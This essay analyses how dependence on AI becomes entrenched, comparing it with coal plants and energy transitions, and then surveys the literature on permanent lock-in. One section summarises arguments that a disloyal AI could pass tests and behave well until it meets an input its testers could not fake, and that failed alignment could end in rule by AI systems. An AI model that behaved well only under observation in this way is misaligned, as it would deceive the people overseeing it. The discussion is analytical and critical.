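Employers can also stop hiring beginners. In 2025 Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to study the jobs that AI could affect most, such as programming and customer service. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same jobs had not fallen. The cause is disputed, because interest rates were also rising quickly in late 2022 and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The economists compared workers within the same company to remove the effects of such shocks, but this method can't remove a shock that hit young workers in exposed jobs hardest for reasons unrelated to AI.

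If employers do keep hiring fewer beginners, the effect could last as long as a power plant. A profession of 4,000 people with forty-year careers needs 100 recruits a year. If employers take on only 50 a year for a decade, the profession ends up 500 people short. Even if employers make up the shortfall immediately afterwards, the new recruits will have up to ten years' less experience than the missing people would have had. The shortage will reach the senior ranks as the last people who learned without AI retire.

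### Work that has outgrown its staff

An organization that uses AI often takes on more work or employs fewer people, so it can be unable to go back to working without AI even if its staff keep their skills. Suppose a doctor at the hospital that drafts its discharge letters with AI needs 5 minutes to correct a draft and would need 20 to write the letter. Over 144,000 letters a year, AI saves 36,000 hours, about the working time of 21 doctors. If the hospital fills that time with more patients, it would have to hire about 21 doctors or treat fewer people to go back to writing letters without AI.

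Breast screening shows the same effect. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial in which 105,934 women received either standard screening, with two radiologists reading each mammogram, or screening with AI-supported reading. AI cut the reading work by 44 percent. At that rate, a program that needed 100 radiologists for reading could manage with 56, but it would have to increase that staff by 79 percent to return to the old method. Radiologists take years to train, so the program couldn't do this quickly if too few were available to hire.

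Patients would also be worse off if a screening program stopped using AI. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was no worse. A health service that abandoned AI would therefore find about 140 fewer cancers for every 100,000 women it screened. This is a good reason to keep the system, whether or not the program could still stop using it.

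Software can outgrow its staff in a similar way. Suppose a company has 10 programmers who can each maintain 50,000 lines of code. If AI agents help them expand their software to 3 million lines, the company would need 60 programmers to maintain it without AI. As Klotz points out, the company keeps its code when it changes AI suppliers, but it would still need some AI to maintain that code unless it hired 50 more programmers or deleted software it doesn't need. Both are harder if nobody on the staff has read the code, because someone would first have to work out what it does. The engineers in Anthropic's trial had the most trouble with this kind of diagnosis.

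### Rivals and the delegation model

Competition can keep people using AI even when their skills are intact. Developers complained that the Italian ban threatened their ability to compete with those abroad. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) adapts Arthur's model of competing technologies to explain how such pressure could trap everyone.

In Arthur's model, a technology is worth a fixed amount to each buyer plus a bonus for every earlier adopter. Hila replaces the fixed amount with the quality of the result divided by the effort it takes:

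U_A(n_A) = P_A(n_A) / C_A + r × n_A

Here A is the path of delegating work to AI with little checking, and n_A is the number of people who follow it. U_A is what the path is worth to each of them, P_A the quality of the outcome, C_A the effort, and r the gain from each person on the same path, for example through shared templates and deadlines. Hila adds that P_A falls as n_A rises. Uncaught errors pass from one person's work into another's, and people who rarely check lose the ability to check. Hila's text is looser than the formula, since it allows quality to rise while few people delegate and to fall only beyond a threshold.

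In an invented example, 100 analysts each choose between careful work and delegation. Careful work has a quality of 90 and takes 6 hours, so it is worth 15 points an hour. Delegated work takes 3 hours, and its quality is 90 minus half a point for each analyst who delegates. Each analyst also gains 0.1 points for every person who makes the same choice, including themselves.

| Analysts who delegate | Quality of delegated work | Value of delegating | Value of careful work |
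|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 25.0 |
| 1 | 89.5 | 29.9 | 24.9 |
| 50 | 65 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| 99 | 40.5 | 23.4 | 15.1 |
| 100 | 40 | 23.3 | – |

Delegating is worth more than careful work no matter how many others delegate, so everyone ends up delegating. Each analyst then gets 23.3 points, less than the 25 they got when nobody delegated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Once everyone delegates, delegated work is worth only 13.3 points an hour before the bonus, compared with 15 for careful work, but the bonus of 10 for doing what everyone else does keeps the analysts from switching back. Without any bonus, delegation would stop spreading at 90 analysts, where delegated and careful work are worth the same.

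Analysts can escape the lock-in without giving up AI. If a rule requires them to check the AI's work, the task takes 5 hours, quality stays at 90, and each analyst gets 28 points, more than under either of the other arrangements. But anyone who skips the check saves two hours, so the rule has to be enforced. Hila argues that institutions can enforce it through audits, disclosure rules and penalties. He also thinks that a stubborn minority who verify everything may prevent complete lock-in.

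The model is not based on measurements, and its outcome depends on how fast quality falls. If delegated work lost a tenth of a point per delegator instead of half a point, its quality would still be 80 when everyone delegated, and each analyst would get 36.7 points, far more than before. Better AI would also slow the decline. The formula does not account for any loss of skill among people who delegate. If practice matters, careful work would be worth less than 15 points an hour to someone who had delegated for years, and the trap would be harder to escape than the example suggests.

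### Organizations that have gone back

Many companies say that AI has had no effect on their profits. This weakens any claim that they are locked in, since a company that has gained little should lose little by stopping. Adoption is also often partial, so some employees still do the work the old way and could teach the others.

Some organizations have stopped using AI systems. Zhou's own unit at Stanford tried one for colonoscopy for three months and found no significant difference in detection rates, which were 40.1 percent with AI and 41.8 percent without it. The unit didn't continue with the system, though the question remains under discussion. The trial was short, and the unit's doctors were still using their old method.

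Some companies have also partly reversed their replacement of staff with AI. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. The following year its chief executive said the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again, though the AI still handled most conversations. In 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had introduced an AI voice system for callers, withdrew a plan to cut 45 jobs because it still needed the staff.

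These reversals were easy for reasons that may not last. Klarna could find new agents because customer service takes weeks of training rather than years, and the bank reversed its decision soon after announcing it. Neither had to rebuild a profession. The cases show that organizations can stop using AI where it disappoints them, which is also when they lose the least by stopping. They are weak evidence about work such as reading mammograms, where AI has helped and employers may no longer have enough people to replace it.

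### Whether a substitute exists

Coal became easier to abandon once cheap alternatives existed. Gas replaced much of it in Britain, and wind, solar power and batteries can now replace more of it without the emissions. Customers still get electricity and seldom need to know which plant supplies it. For most tasks that AI has taken over, however, the alternative is people doing the work themselves, sometimes with ordinary software, as the Pentagon's analysts did when they went back to Excel.

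Solar power gets cheaper as more people buy it, even while coal plants are still running, but the human skills that could replace AI deteriorate when people stop using them. The better AI gets, the less reason anyone has to practice, so Arthur's increasing returns work against the human substitute. People can also be worse than the AI they would replace. In one trial that Sánchez describes, doctors diagnosing written cases scored 74 percent unaided and 76 percent with GPT-4, while the model alone scored 92 percent. Written cases leave out much of what a doctor does at the bedside, but a hospital that lost such a tool could find its doctors a disappointing substitute.

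Keeping doctors able to work without AI costs money. The Decoder reports that experts responded to the Polish study by calling for regular practice without AI and monitoring of doctors' performance. If the hospital asked its doctors to write one discharge letter in ten by hand, at 15 extra minutes a letter, the practice would take 3,600 hours a year, or $360,000 at $100 an hour. The AI model itself costs $7,200 a year. The practice would use only a tenth of the time that AI saves, so it is affordable, but a hospital under pressure to cut costs could easily drop it. Germany has the same problem with the closed coal plants it keeps in reserve, although plants don't lose skills when they go unused.

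*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 70 percent of American nurses and 77 percent of physicians feared losing skills through reliance on AI. That fear could make them willing to practice those skills, but the survey doesn't show whether their employers would pay for the practice.

Some skills may not be worth keeping up. The surgeon Nabil Chehade said at a Newsweek event that he once worried about younger colleagues who had trained on keyhole and robotic surgery and couldn't open an abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening the patient, so the old skill mattered less. People don't need to keep up a skill that a better technique has made unnecessary, just as they don't need to keep a coal plant once the grid can do without it. This is reassuring only while the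 new technique is available. A surgeon who can't open an abdomen still has the robot, but a doctor who has forgotten how to write a discharge letter has no alternative when the AI is down.

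## How fast each kind of lock-in sets

Setting time is the time from first deployment until reversal becomes hard. It is separate from how long lock-in lasts and how hard it is to undo. A hospital can start using AI to draft letters in an afternoon, but it may take months or years before its doctors lose the habit of writing the letters themselves or its budget depends on the hours saved. The Pentagon came to depend on Claude within one or two years and removed it in seven to eight months, so its dependence set quickly but was fairly easy to undo. A coal plant's owner has sunk the money by opening day, and the plant may then run for forty years.

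How long lock-in takes to set depends on how expensive reversal must be to count as lock-in. Suppose a company uses AI for its invoices, and the cost of returning to the old method rises by $10,000 a month as trained clerks leave. Lock-in takes 10 months if the threshold is $100,000 and 30 months if it is $300,000.

### How long fossil fuels took

Coal passed 25 percent of the world's energy supply in 1871, more than 500 years after the first commercial mines opened in England. Oil reached that share in 1953, 94 years after Edwin Drake drilled his pioneering well in Pennsylvania. Sovacool (2016), in *The history and politics of energy transitions*, took these dates mostly from the geographer Vaclav Smil. Growth usually sped up after a slow start. In the United States, coal took 103 years to supply 5 percent of energy and only 26 more to reach 25 percent.

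A fuel's market share is a poor guide to lock-in. Denmark generated about 90 percent of its electricity from oil in 1976, but by 1981 it generated 95 percent from coal. Oil's dominance did not make it hard to replace, although the replacement was another fossil fuel.

Individual plants lock in much faster. A coal plant usually takes about four years to build and a large gas plant two to three, after a year or more of permits and financing. France began work on three nuclear sites as soon as it announced its reactor program in 1974, and the first reactor at each began supplying power in 1980. The owner spends most of the money before a plant opens, so the best time to stop it is while it is being planned and built. E.On cancelled its Kingsnorth coal plant two years after the local council approved it, before building anything it would have had to abandon.

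### The dispute over how fast energy transitions run

Most historians of energy thought that large changes in energy supply take decades or longer. In 2016 the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool challenged this view in *How long will it take?*, and Arnulf Grubler, Charlie Wilson and Gregory Nemet, who study how technologies spread, replied in the same journal.

Sovacool's evidence was ten transitions that each took between 1 and 16 years. In nine, the new technology grew from 1 to 25 percent of its market, and in the other, Ontario went from 25 percent coal power to none. The transitions affected almost a billion people, but more than four fifths of them got a better cooking stove through programs in China and Indonesia, a much smaller change than replacing a country's power plants.

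Sovacool acknowledged that the answer depends on the chosen start date. The table applies some of his dates to four of his cases.

| Transition | End point | Later start | Years | Earlier start | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioning in the US | 25% of people have it, 1963 | Cheap window units, 1947 | 16 | First modern system, 1902 | 61 |
| Nuclear power in France | Almost 40% of electricity, 1982 | National program, 1974 | 8 | First French research reactor, 1948 | 34 |
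| Flex-fuel cars in Brazil | 90% of new cars, 2009 | First sales, 2004 | 5 | Invention, 1980 | 29 |
| Oil in Kuwait | Over 90% of energy, 1950 | Commercial production, 1946 | 4 | First concession, 1934 | 16 |

Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, also objected to the end point. Sovacool stopped at 25 percent of a market, while the historical studies measured the time to reach 50 percent, so his cases looked faster. They doubled his times to correct for this, which gave a range of 6 to 32 years.

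Doubling the time to reach 25 percent seems to overestimate the time to reach 50 percent. Grubler and colleagues recommend the logistic curve, an S-shaped path on which the time between two market shares is proportional to the change in ln(s/(1 − s)), where s is the share. That expression is about −4.6 at 1 percent, −1.1 at 25 percent and 0 at 50 percent, so going from 1 to 50 percent takes 4.6/3.5, or about 1.3 times as long as going from 1 to 25 percent. This gives a corrected range of about 4 to 21 years. Both the original and corrected ranges are far below the 47 to 69 years that they cite for western European economies in the twentieth century, so the choice of end point explains little of the gap.

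Their other objections are stronger. Sovacool started counting at a 1 percent share, which leaves out the years when engineers and early buyers are still making a technology work. This formative phase lasted 22 years on average across 16 energy technologies. Countries that adopt later can skip much of it because others have already got the technology working.

Sovacool's Brazilian figure also measures sales instead of cars on the road. Flex-fuel cars, which run on any mix of gasoline and ethanol, made up 90 percent of sales in 2009 but only 40 percent of registered cars in 2010. American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters to all new cars within a year, but it took ten years for 80 percent of cars on the road to have one.

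More complex transitions also take longer. Grubler and colleagues measured how long changes in transport took to go from 10 to 90 percent complete in the United States and the Soviet Union. Replacing steam locomotives took 12 or 13 years, because the tracks were already there. Improving the tracks took 26 or 27 years, and building the railway network took 54 years in the United States and 37 in the Soviet Union. The whole system of railways, roads, waterways and airways took 80 years in both countries.

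Sovacool and Geels, in *Further reflections on the temporality of energy transitions*, replied that analysts should look separately at different parts and scales of an energy system. Seen this way, the two sides' facts are mostly compatible, because people can replace a device quickly when everything around it stays the same, but building a new system takes decades.

AI includes both kinds of change. A chatbot runs on phones, browsers and internet connections that people already have, so it can spread quickly, like a new locomotive on existing tracks. Building the data centers and power plants behind it is more like building the railway. How fast AI seems to have spread also depends on the start date. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but researchers had been developing neural networks, the type of program behind it, since the 1950s.

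### How many people and firms use AI

OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. A person who asks it one question in a week counts the same as one who uses it all day.

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI every two weeks since September 2023, when 3.7 percent said they had used it in the previous two weeks. By late 2025 the share was about 10 percent (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", which leaves out a firm that uses it only for bookkeeping. In November 2025 the bureau changed the wording to "any of its business functions", and the share rose to 17.3 percent.

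The two series are not comparable. Under the new wording, use rose to 24.6 percent by early October 2026, according to the bureau's figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The change in wording therefore raised the figure by about as much as the next eleven months of growth.

The bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new question adds that the technology was formerly called AI (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share of firms answering yes fell slightly to 24.2 percent, while the share answering that they did not know rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Among firms that answered yes or no, the yes share rose from 27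 to 28 percent. The new wording probably caused the small fall in the overall yes share, though nobody has shown that.

Other surveys give much higher figures because they count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares several of them.

| What the survey counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in any business function | December 2025 | 18% |
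| Workers using generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers using it daily | November 2025 | 12% |
| Workers whose firm uses AI, according to its executives | November 2025 | 78% |

Firm size explains less than half of the gap between 18 and 78 percent, although Allen attributes much of the gap to it. Most American firms are tiny, while most employees work for large firms, which use AI more. By October 2026, about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weighted the bureau's survey answers by employment and got 32 percent. The remaining 46 points of the gap must come from differences in the questions, the firms sampled and the people who answered. Executives may know more about their firm's use of AI, or they may feel pressure to report it.

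Figures for agents are harder to compare. The consultancy McKinsey's 2025 survey included many large companies, and 23 percent of respondents said their organization was expanding its use of an agent system in at least one part of the business. Among small business owners who use AI and had attended a Goldman Sachs training program, 18 percent used agents in August 2026, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). The owners surveyed are not typical of small firms, since 86 percent of them used AI.

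Data centers take longer to set up than the services that run on them. Building one usually takes one to three years, and the wait for a grid connection can be longer. In 2024 xAI said it had set up 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days. It avoided the slowest steps by using an empty factory and bringing in mobile gas turbines.

### Why counting users does not measure entrenchment

Suppose 100 employees at an advertising agency use a chatbot every day to tidy their emails, while an insurer has dismissed its 40 claims clerks and uses one AI system to settle all its claims. A survey of workers would find 100 AI users at the agency and perhaps five at the insurer. If AI became unavailable, the agency would lose a few minutes per employee each day, while the insurer would have to hire and train 40 clerks.

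Most firms currently seem closer to the agency. In the Census Bureau's working paper, 57 percent of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions, and 66 percent use it only to help people with tasks. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over three years. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 15 percent of all the small businesses surveyed had fully integrated AI into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

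Employment figures also support this. Between November 2025 and February 2026, only 2 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that AI had reduced their total employment in the previous six months, so most firms probably still have the people who did the work before. The evidence is weaker for firms that have grown without hiring, because they would also report no reduction.

An organization could measure its lock-in directly by recording how long it would need to restore its old output without AI, what that would cost, and how many of its staff can still do each task unaided. The hospital that has filled the time AI saves with more patients would report that it needs about 21 more doctors. It could check this estimate by switching the system off for a day, though a test that short would miss work that piles up over weeks.

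A US Chamber of Commerce survey found that 78 percent of small businesses that use AI said limiting access would slow their growth, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). The Chamber is a business lobby that campaigns against restrictive rules, and the owners were predicting a loss they had not experienced. Losing any useful tool could slow growth, so slower growth alone would not show lock-in.

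### What turnover does and does not remove

Suppose a government banned new power plants and new AI chips today. If plants last forty years and chips five, and each stock has equal numbers at every age, one fortieth of the existing plants and one fifth of the existing chips would reach the end of their lives each year.

| Years after the bar | Plants closed | Chips retired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 20% |
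| 5 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 20 | 50% | 100% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% |

Real chip stocks are younger because companies have been adding to them. If purchases had doubled every year, the five yearly batches would be in the proportions 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. After two years, only the two oldest batches would have been retired, about 10 percent of the chips (3 in 31) instead of 40 percent. All the chips would still be retired after five years, unless owners who could not buy new ones kept the old ones running, as many probably would.

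If owners may replace whatever wears out, then after five years 12.5 percent of the power plants are new, and the newest will run for another forty years. Every chip is also new, and the data centers can do at least as much work as before. The hospital now produces its letters on different chips and probably with a different model, but it would still need 21 more doctors to write them by hand.

The short life of chips therefore shows how quickly a ban would take effect, but not how quickly people are giving up AI without one. It also gives governments more frequent chances to set conditions, since owners have to buy new chips every few years. A rule that applies only to new power plants would take decades to cover every plant.

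### Noticing harm in time

Lock-in is hard to prevent when it sets faster than people can notice harm and respond. If dependence on an AI system takes two years to set, and it takes three years to notice a problem and two more to pass a rule, the rule arrives three years after the dependence has set. The response alone can take longer than two years. In February 2022 the European Commission proposed the Data Act, which makes it easier to leave a cloud provider, and it did not apply until September 2025.

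A late response can still work if reversal is cheap, so the unlocking cost matters as well. Governments also get some warning of new power plants, because developers need permits and construction takes years. Outsiders get almost no warning when a hospital department starts using an AI system.

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industry and daily life have adjusted to the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. He recommended choosing technologies that are cheap to correct and watching for signs that a decision was wrong, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

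Coal fits the dilemma only partly. It already supplied a quarter of the world's energy in 1871, 25 years before the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much its CO2 could warm the planet and more than a century before the IPCC published its first assessment in 1990. But the average Chinese coal plant was 11 years old in 2018, so it opened around 2007, when governments had known about the danger for at least 17 years. China built plants like these anyway because it needed electricity quickly, already had a large coal industry, and would have had to pay more for wind or solar power.

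The Polish colonoscopy clinics introduced AI in late 2021, and within three months doctors' detection rate without it was lower. The study reporting this appeared in 2025, almost four years after the clinics began using AI. The first half of the dilemma therefore applies, because the possible harm took more than ten times as long to become public as it did to appear.

The second half applies less well so far. The doctors had decades of experience, the clinics could switch the system off, and the Norwegian trial gives some reason to expect the loss to be temporary. Reversal would be much harder in a clinic whose doctors had all trained with AI. Noticing harm also requires records from before AI arrived, which the Polish clinics had. A hospital that never counted the errors in its doctors' own letters would have no baseline for judging the letters they write after years of using AI.

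## Whether AI lock-in could become permanent

People who notice a harm late can often still stop its cause, but they may not be able to undo its effects. When a coal plant closes, its emissions stop, but the warming they caused remains. The IPCC estimated in 2013 that 15 to 40 percent of emitted CO2 stays in the air for more than 1,000 years. The oceans slowly absorb some of the rest, but they also take up less heat as they warm. These two effects roughly cancel, so the temperature stays nearly level for centuries unless someone removes carbon from the air.

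The IPCC's best estimate is that each 1,000 Gt of CO2 warms the world by 0.45°C. A 1 GW coal plant that emits 168 million tonnes over forty years would add about 0.00008°C, a tiny amount that adds to the warming from every other plant. At an assumed price of $300 a tonne, removing the plant's CO2 would cost about $50 billion. Erickson and colleagues estimate that a carbon price only about a tenth as high would be enough to replace coal plants early.

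AI deployments can also have effects that outlast them. Closing a data center does not remove the CO2 its gas plant has already emitted, and doctors who never learned to work without an AI tool will still lack those skills after it is withdrawn. The closest equivalent of emitted CO2 is a model whose weights have been published, because the developer cannot recall the copies others have downloaded.

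### Publishing a model

A developer that publishes a model's trained parameters, or weights, cannot take them back. Sharing them with a limited group can also be irreversible. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta could ask websites to remove them, but it could not erase the copies on people's own computers.

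A tonne of CO2 emitted in 1960 is still warming the planet, whereas a model published in 2023 is far behind those of 2026, and few people would choose it for serious work. The old model keeps its abilities, however. If it could find a flaw in a program in 2023, it still can, and users are safe from that flaw only if someone has since fixed it. Where defenses improve slowly, as they might against a poison, the model's age offers less protection. People can also train their copies further or remove the developer's safeguards, so an old model can become more dangerous than it was on release.

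Large models need expensive chips, which limits who can run them, and a government could stop companies from offering a particular model as a service. Either limit reduces the model's use without removing the copies. The first publication of a model matters most, because the thousandth copy adds little to the danger. By contrast, every tonne of CO2 adds to warming, so cutting emissions helps at any stage.

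The same permanence can loosen lock-in, because no supplier can retire a copy that a user already has.

### The argument for lock-in that lasts millions of years

Some researchers describe a different kind of permanence, in which the cause of the lock-in never stops. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim only that such institutions would be feasible, and say little about how likely they are.

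They also use the term lock-in differently from energy researchers, to mean a sharp drop in uncertainty about some feature of the distant future. A ruler who could change the law without difficulty, but predictably never will, would meet this definition. The philosopher William MacAskill adopts it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and treats lock-in as a large amount of predictable path dependence.

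The idea was not well developed before the 2022 report. Holden Karnofsky had made a similar argument in a series of essays, but in his Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* he called his own treatment "pretty hand-wavy". He could cite only informal notes by Jess Riedel, who later co-wrote the 2022 report. The report's argument depends on goals that survive copying, an institution that keeps carrying them out, and an actor powerful enough to protect that institution.

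#### Whether goals can survive copying

Written rules preserve only part of what their writers wanted. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology invented since. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing a whole digital mind that understands the goals to be preserved and can judge new cases.

Computers can make such a copy very durable. Suppose a stored digit has a 1 percent chance of flipping each year. If an institution keeps 21 copies and resets them all to the majority value every year, at least 11 must flip in the same year to corrupt it. The chance of that in any given year is about 3 in 100 quadrillion, so the digit would almost certainly survive a million years. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them in different places.

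Durable storage does not guarantee stable values. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person and still change their values. He writes that software can also last forever, yet it "consistently rots". An AI that governs also has to learn about a changing world, and what it learns could shift its goals even if its data is stored without error.

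Finnveden and colleagues reply that an institution could restart the original mind for each important decision. It could brief several copies differently and compare their answers to find judgments that depended on how the facts were presented. It could also forbid topics that kept producing disagreement and, in the extreme case, halt philosophy and technology altogether.

I find the reply convincing for storage and less so for government. Software mostly stops working because the systems around it change, and a restarted mind would face the same problem. "AGI and Lock-In" makes its most confident claim about lock-in on Earth for millions of years, because such lock-in is compatible with complete stagnation. Permanent lock-in may therefore require rulers willing to give up nearly all progress.

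#### Whether AI could keep an institution loyal

Past regimes often ended because a leader died, soldiers changed sides, new technology altered people's values or another country invaded. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. AI officials would not age, and if they shared the regime's goals they would have no reason to rebel. However, an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, found that removing aging alone would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer.

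MacAskill describes how a dominant power could enforce a constitution. It would train an AGI to uphold the text, put the army and police under AI systems that obey the constitution, and store copies of the AGI in many places. It would periodically reload the original AGI to check that the copies still follow the text's intended meaning.

Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI a chosen goal, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think a ruler would face an easier version of it because human-level AI would be enough, a slow and expensive method would do, and small errors in the goals might not matter. A ruler could also test each system in thousands of simulated crises.

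They acknowledge that testing could miss a disloyal system that behaves well until it sees something its testers could not fake, such as the solution to a mathematical problem that the testers could not solve themselves. They suggest supervising the system whenever such an input appears and inspecting its internal workings. It is uncertain whether inspection will work well enough, but they think it more likely than not that a determined institution could eventually make it work.

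They add that if alignment fails, the likely result is rule by AI systems with goals nobody chose, not a return to ordinary politics. That may be right, but it does not support the claim that people could lock in goals of their choice, and it leaves open whether the AI systems' rule would be stable.

#### Whether anyone could gain enough power

A dominant institution would also have to stop people from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 someone could rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain for $10 an hour. Using them to watch one person around the clock would have cost $87,600 a year, and watching 8 billion people about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the world's annual output.

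They expect the cost to fall because the price of computing has historically dropped by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. A decade at the slowest rate would cut it to about $117 trillion, which is still unaffordable, while a decade at the fastest would cut it to $2.3 trillion. The institution might also need far less surveillance, only enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving to found a rival civilization in space. MacAskill suggests that it might need none if it could design citizens who approve of it.

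Hanson doubts that a single ruler would emerge. Immortality would not produce one, he argues, because long-lived beings can compete indefinitely, as bacteria do. He thinks the argument requires one AI to surpass the rest of humanity very quickly, which he considers unlikely. MacAskill replies in effect that no single ruler is necessary, since a country could lock in its own institutions and keep a stable share of world power. Countries could also sign treaties and build AI systems to enforce them.

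Hanson also warns that efforts to prevent lock-in could cause it. MacAskill's 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*, favors international rules that keep any one country or set of values from dominating while people reflect. Hanson argues that an authority strong enough to enforce such rules could itself freeze values. MacAskill describes a related "lock-in paradox", in which preventing a thorough lock-in may require locking in some institutions.

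No society has stayed fixed for long, which seems to count against permanent lock-in, but a long period of change could still end in a stable state. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles. Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that a small annual chance accumulates. If the world had a 0.1 percent chance each year of entering a permanently stable state, the chance of having done so would be 63 percent after 1,000 years and over 99 percent after 5,000. This argument works only if the annual chance does not shrink toward zero, and nobody knows whether there is any such chance.

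Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it did not encounter aliens. This is a judgment that no experiment could test.

### Losing control gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how lock-in could become permanent without a dictator. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, spending and consent. For example, a government that gets most of its taxes from workers has to worry about strikes. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did most of the administration, the government could ignore workers with few consequences for itself. Each step could be a sensible local choice, like the hospital's decision to fill the time it saved with more patients.

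If people lost power in one area, they would lose it faster in others. Companies with fewer human employees would have less reason to oppose laws that harm workers, and voters who got their news from AI systems might not notice the change. Kulveit and colleagues expect the result to be effectively irreversible, because people would no longer have the economic and political power to reverse it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse, when people also notice what is happening to them and organize against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers won limits on AI after their 2023 strike. He argues that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than earlier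 workers were.

Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger job protection than the United States, and China's government controls both AI companies and public debate more tightly. Several different paths are therefore more likely than a single worldwide slide into disempowerment. He adds that fear of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology arrives, a disruption he calls a social singularity.

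Jedlička's examples only partly answer Kulveit and colleagues. He acknowledges that the machine breakers had little lasting effect, and power looms spread anyway. The writers had leverage because studios still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which employers no longer need workers, so resistance would have to succeed before then. Jedlička also concedes that society could follow the gradual path for a long time before any revolt, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. People whose income depends on AI would have reason to defend it, much as mining towns defended coal.

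If Jedlička is right, resistance will probably grow over the next few years as AI takes over more work, and some governments will probably slow its use. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people's bargaining power will probably shrink over the same period, even where they dislike the change.

### Feedback between models and beliefs

Beliefs could also become entrenched if AI models learn ideas from people and then teach those ideas back to them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, using a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

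In the mathematical model, many users and one AI try to estimate the same unknown number. In each round, every user takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement and combines it with the AI's estimate. The AI bases its estimate on what the users believe. Users treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own earlier evidence again when it comes back to them through the AI.

The result depends on this quantity:

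(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2

Here N − 1 is the number of users, λ1 is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ2 is the weight each user gives to the AI's. With 100 users and weights of 0.1, the quantity is 1. Below 1, everyone eventually finds the right number. Above 1, confidence in old evidence grows each time it passes from users to the AI and back. At 1.1, it grows 117-fold in 50 loops, while each new measurement adds only as much confidence as before, so the group becomes certain of whatever its early errors suggested.

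Whether having many users makes the threshold easy to cross depends on how the AI weighs them. If it gives all of them together the weight of one person, λ1 is 1/(N − 1) and the quantity equals λ2, so lock-in requires users to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups grow, and that fact-checking and knowledge an AI gains from sources other than human opinion also work against lock-in.

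One simulation gave 100 copies of a small language model opinions on four topics from an online debate forum. In each round, these agents consulted another copy that acted as an expert but had formed its view from theirs. The agents' average opinion on whether people would remember Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring started near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1 and ended near 0.9. Opinions on all four topics converged near 0.9 or 0.1. Since every agent was the same model and none received new evidence, the convergence could partly reflect that model's tendencies, and it is weak evidence of how people would behave.

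The real conversations came from WildChat, a set of 837,989 chats between 167,062 people and OpenAI's models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety on these topics fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. At each of the three model updates they could examine, the trend in their main measure turned downward.

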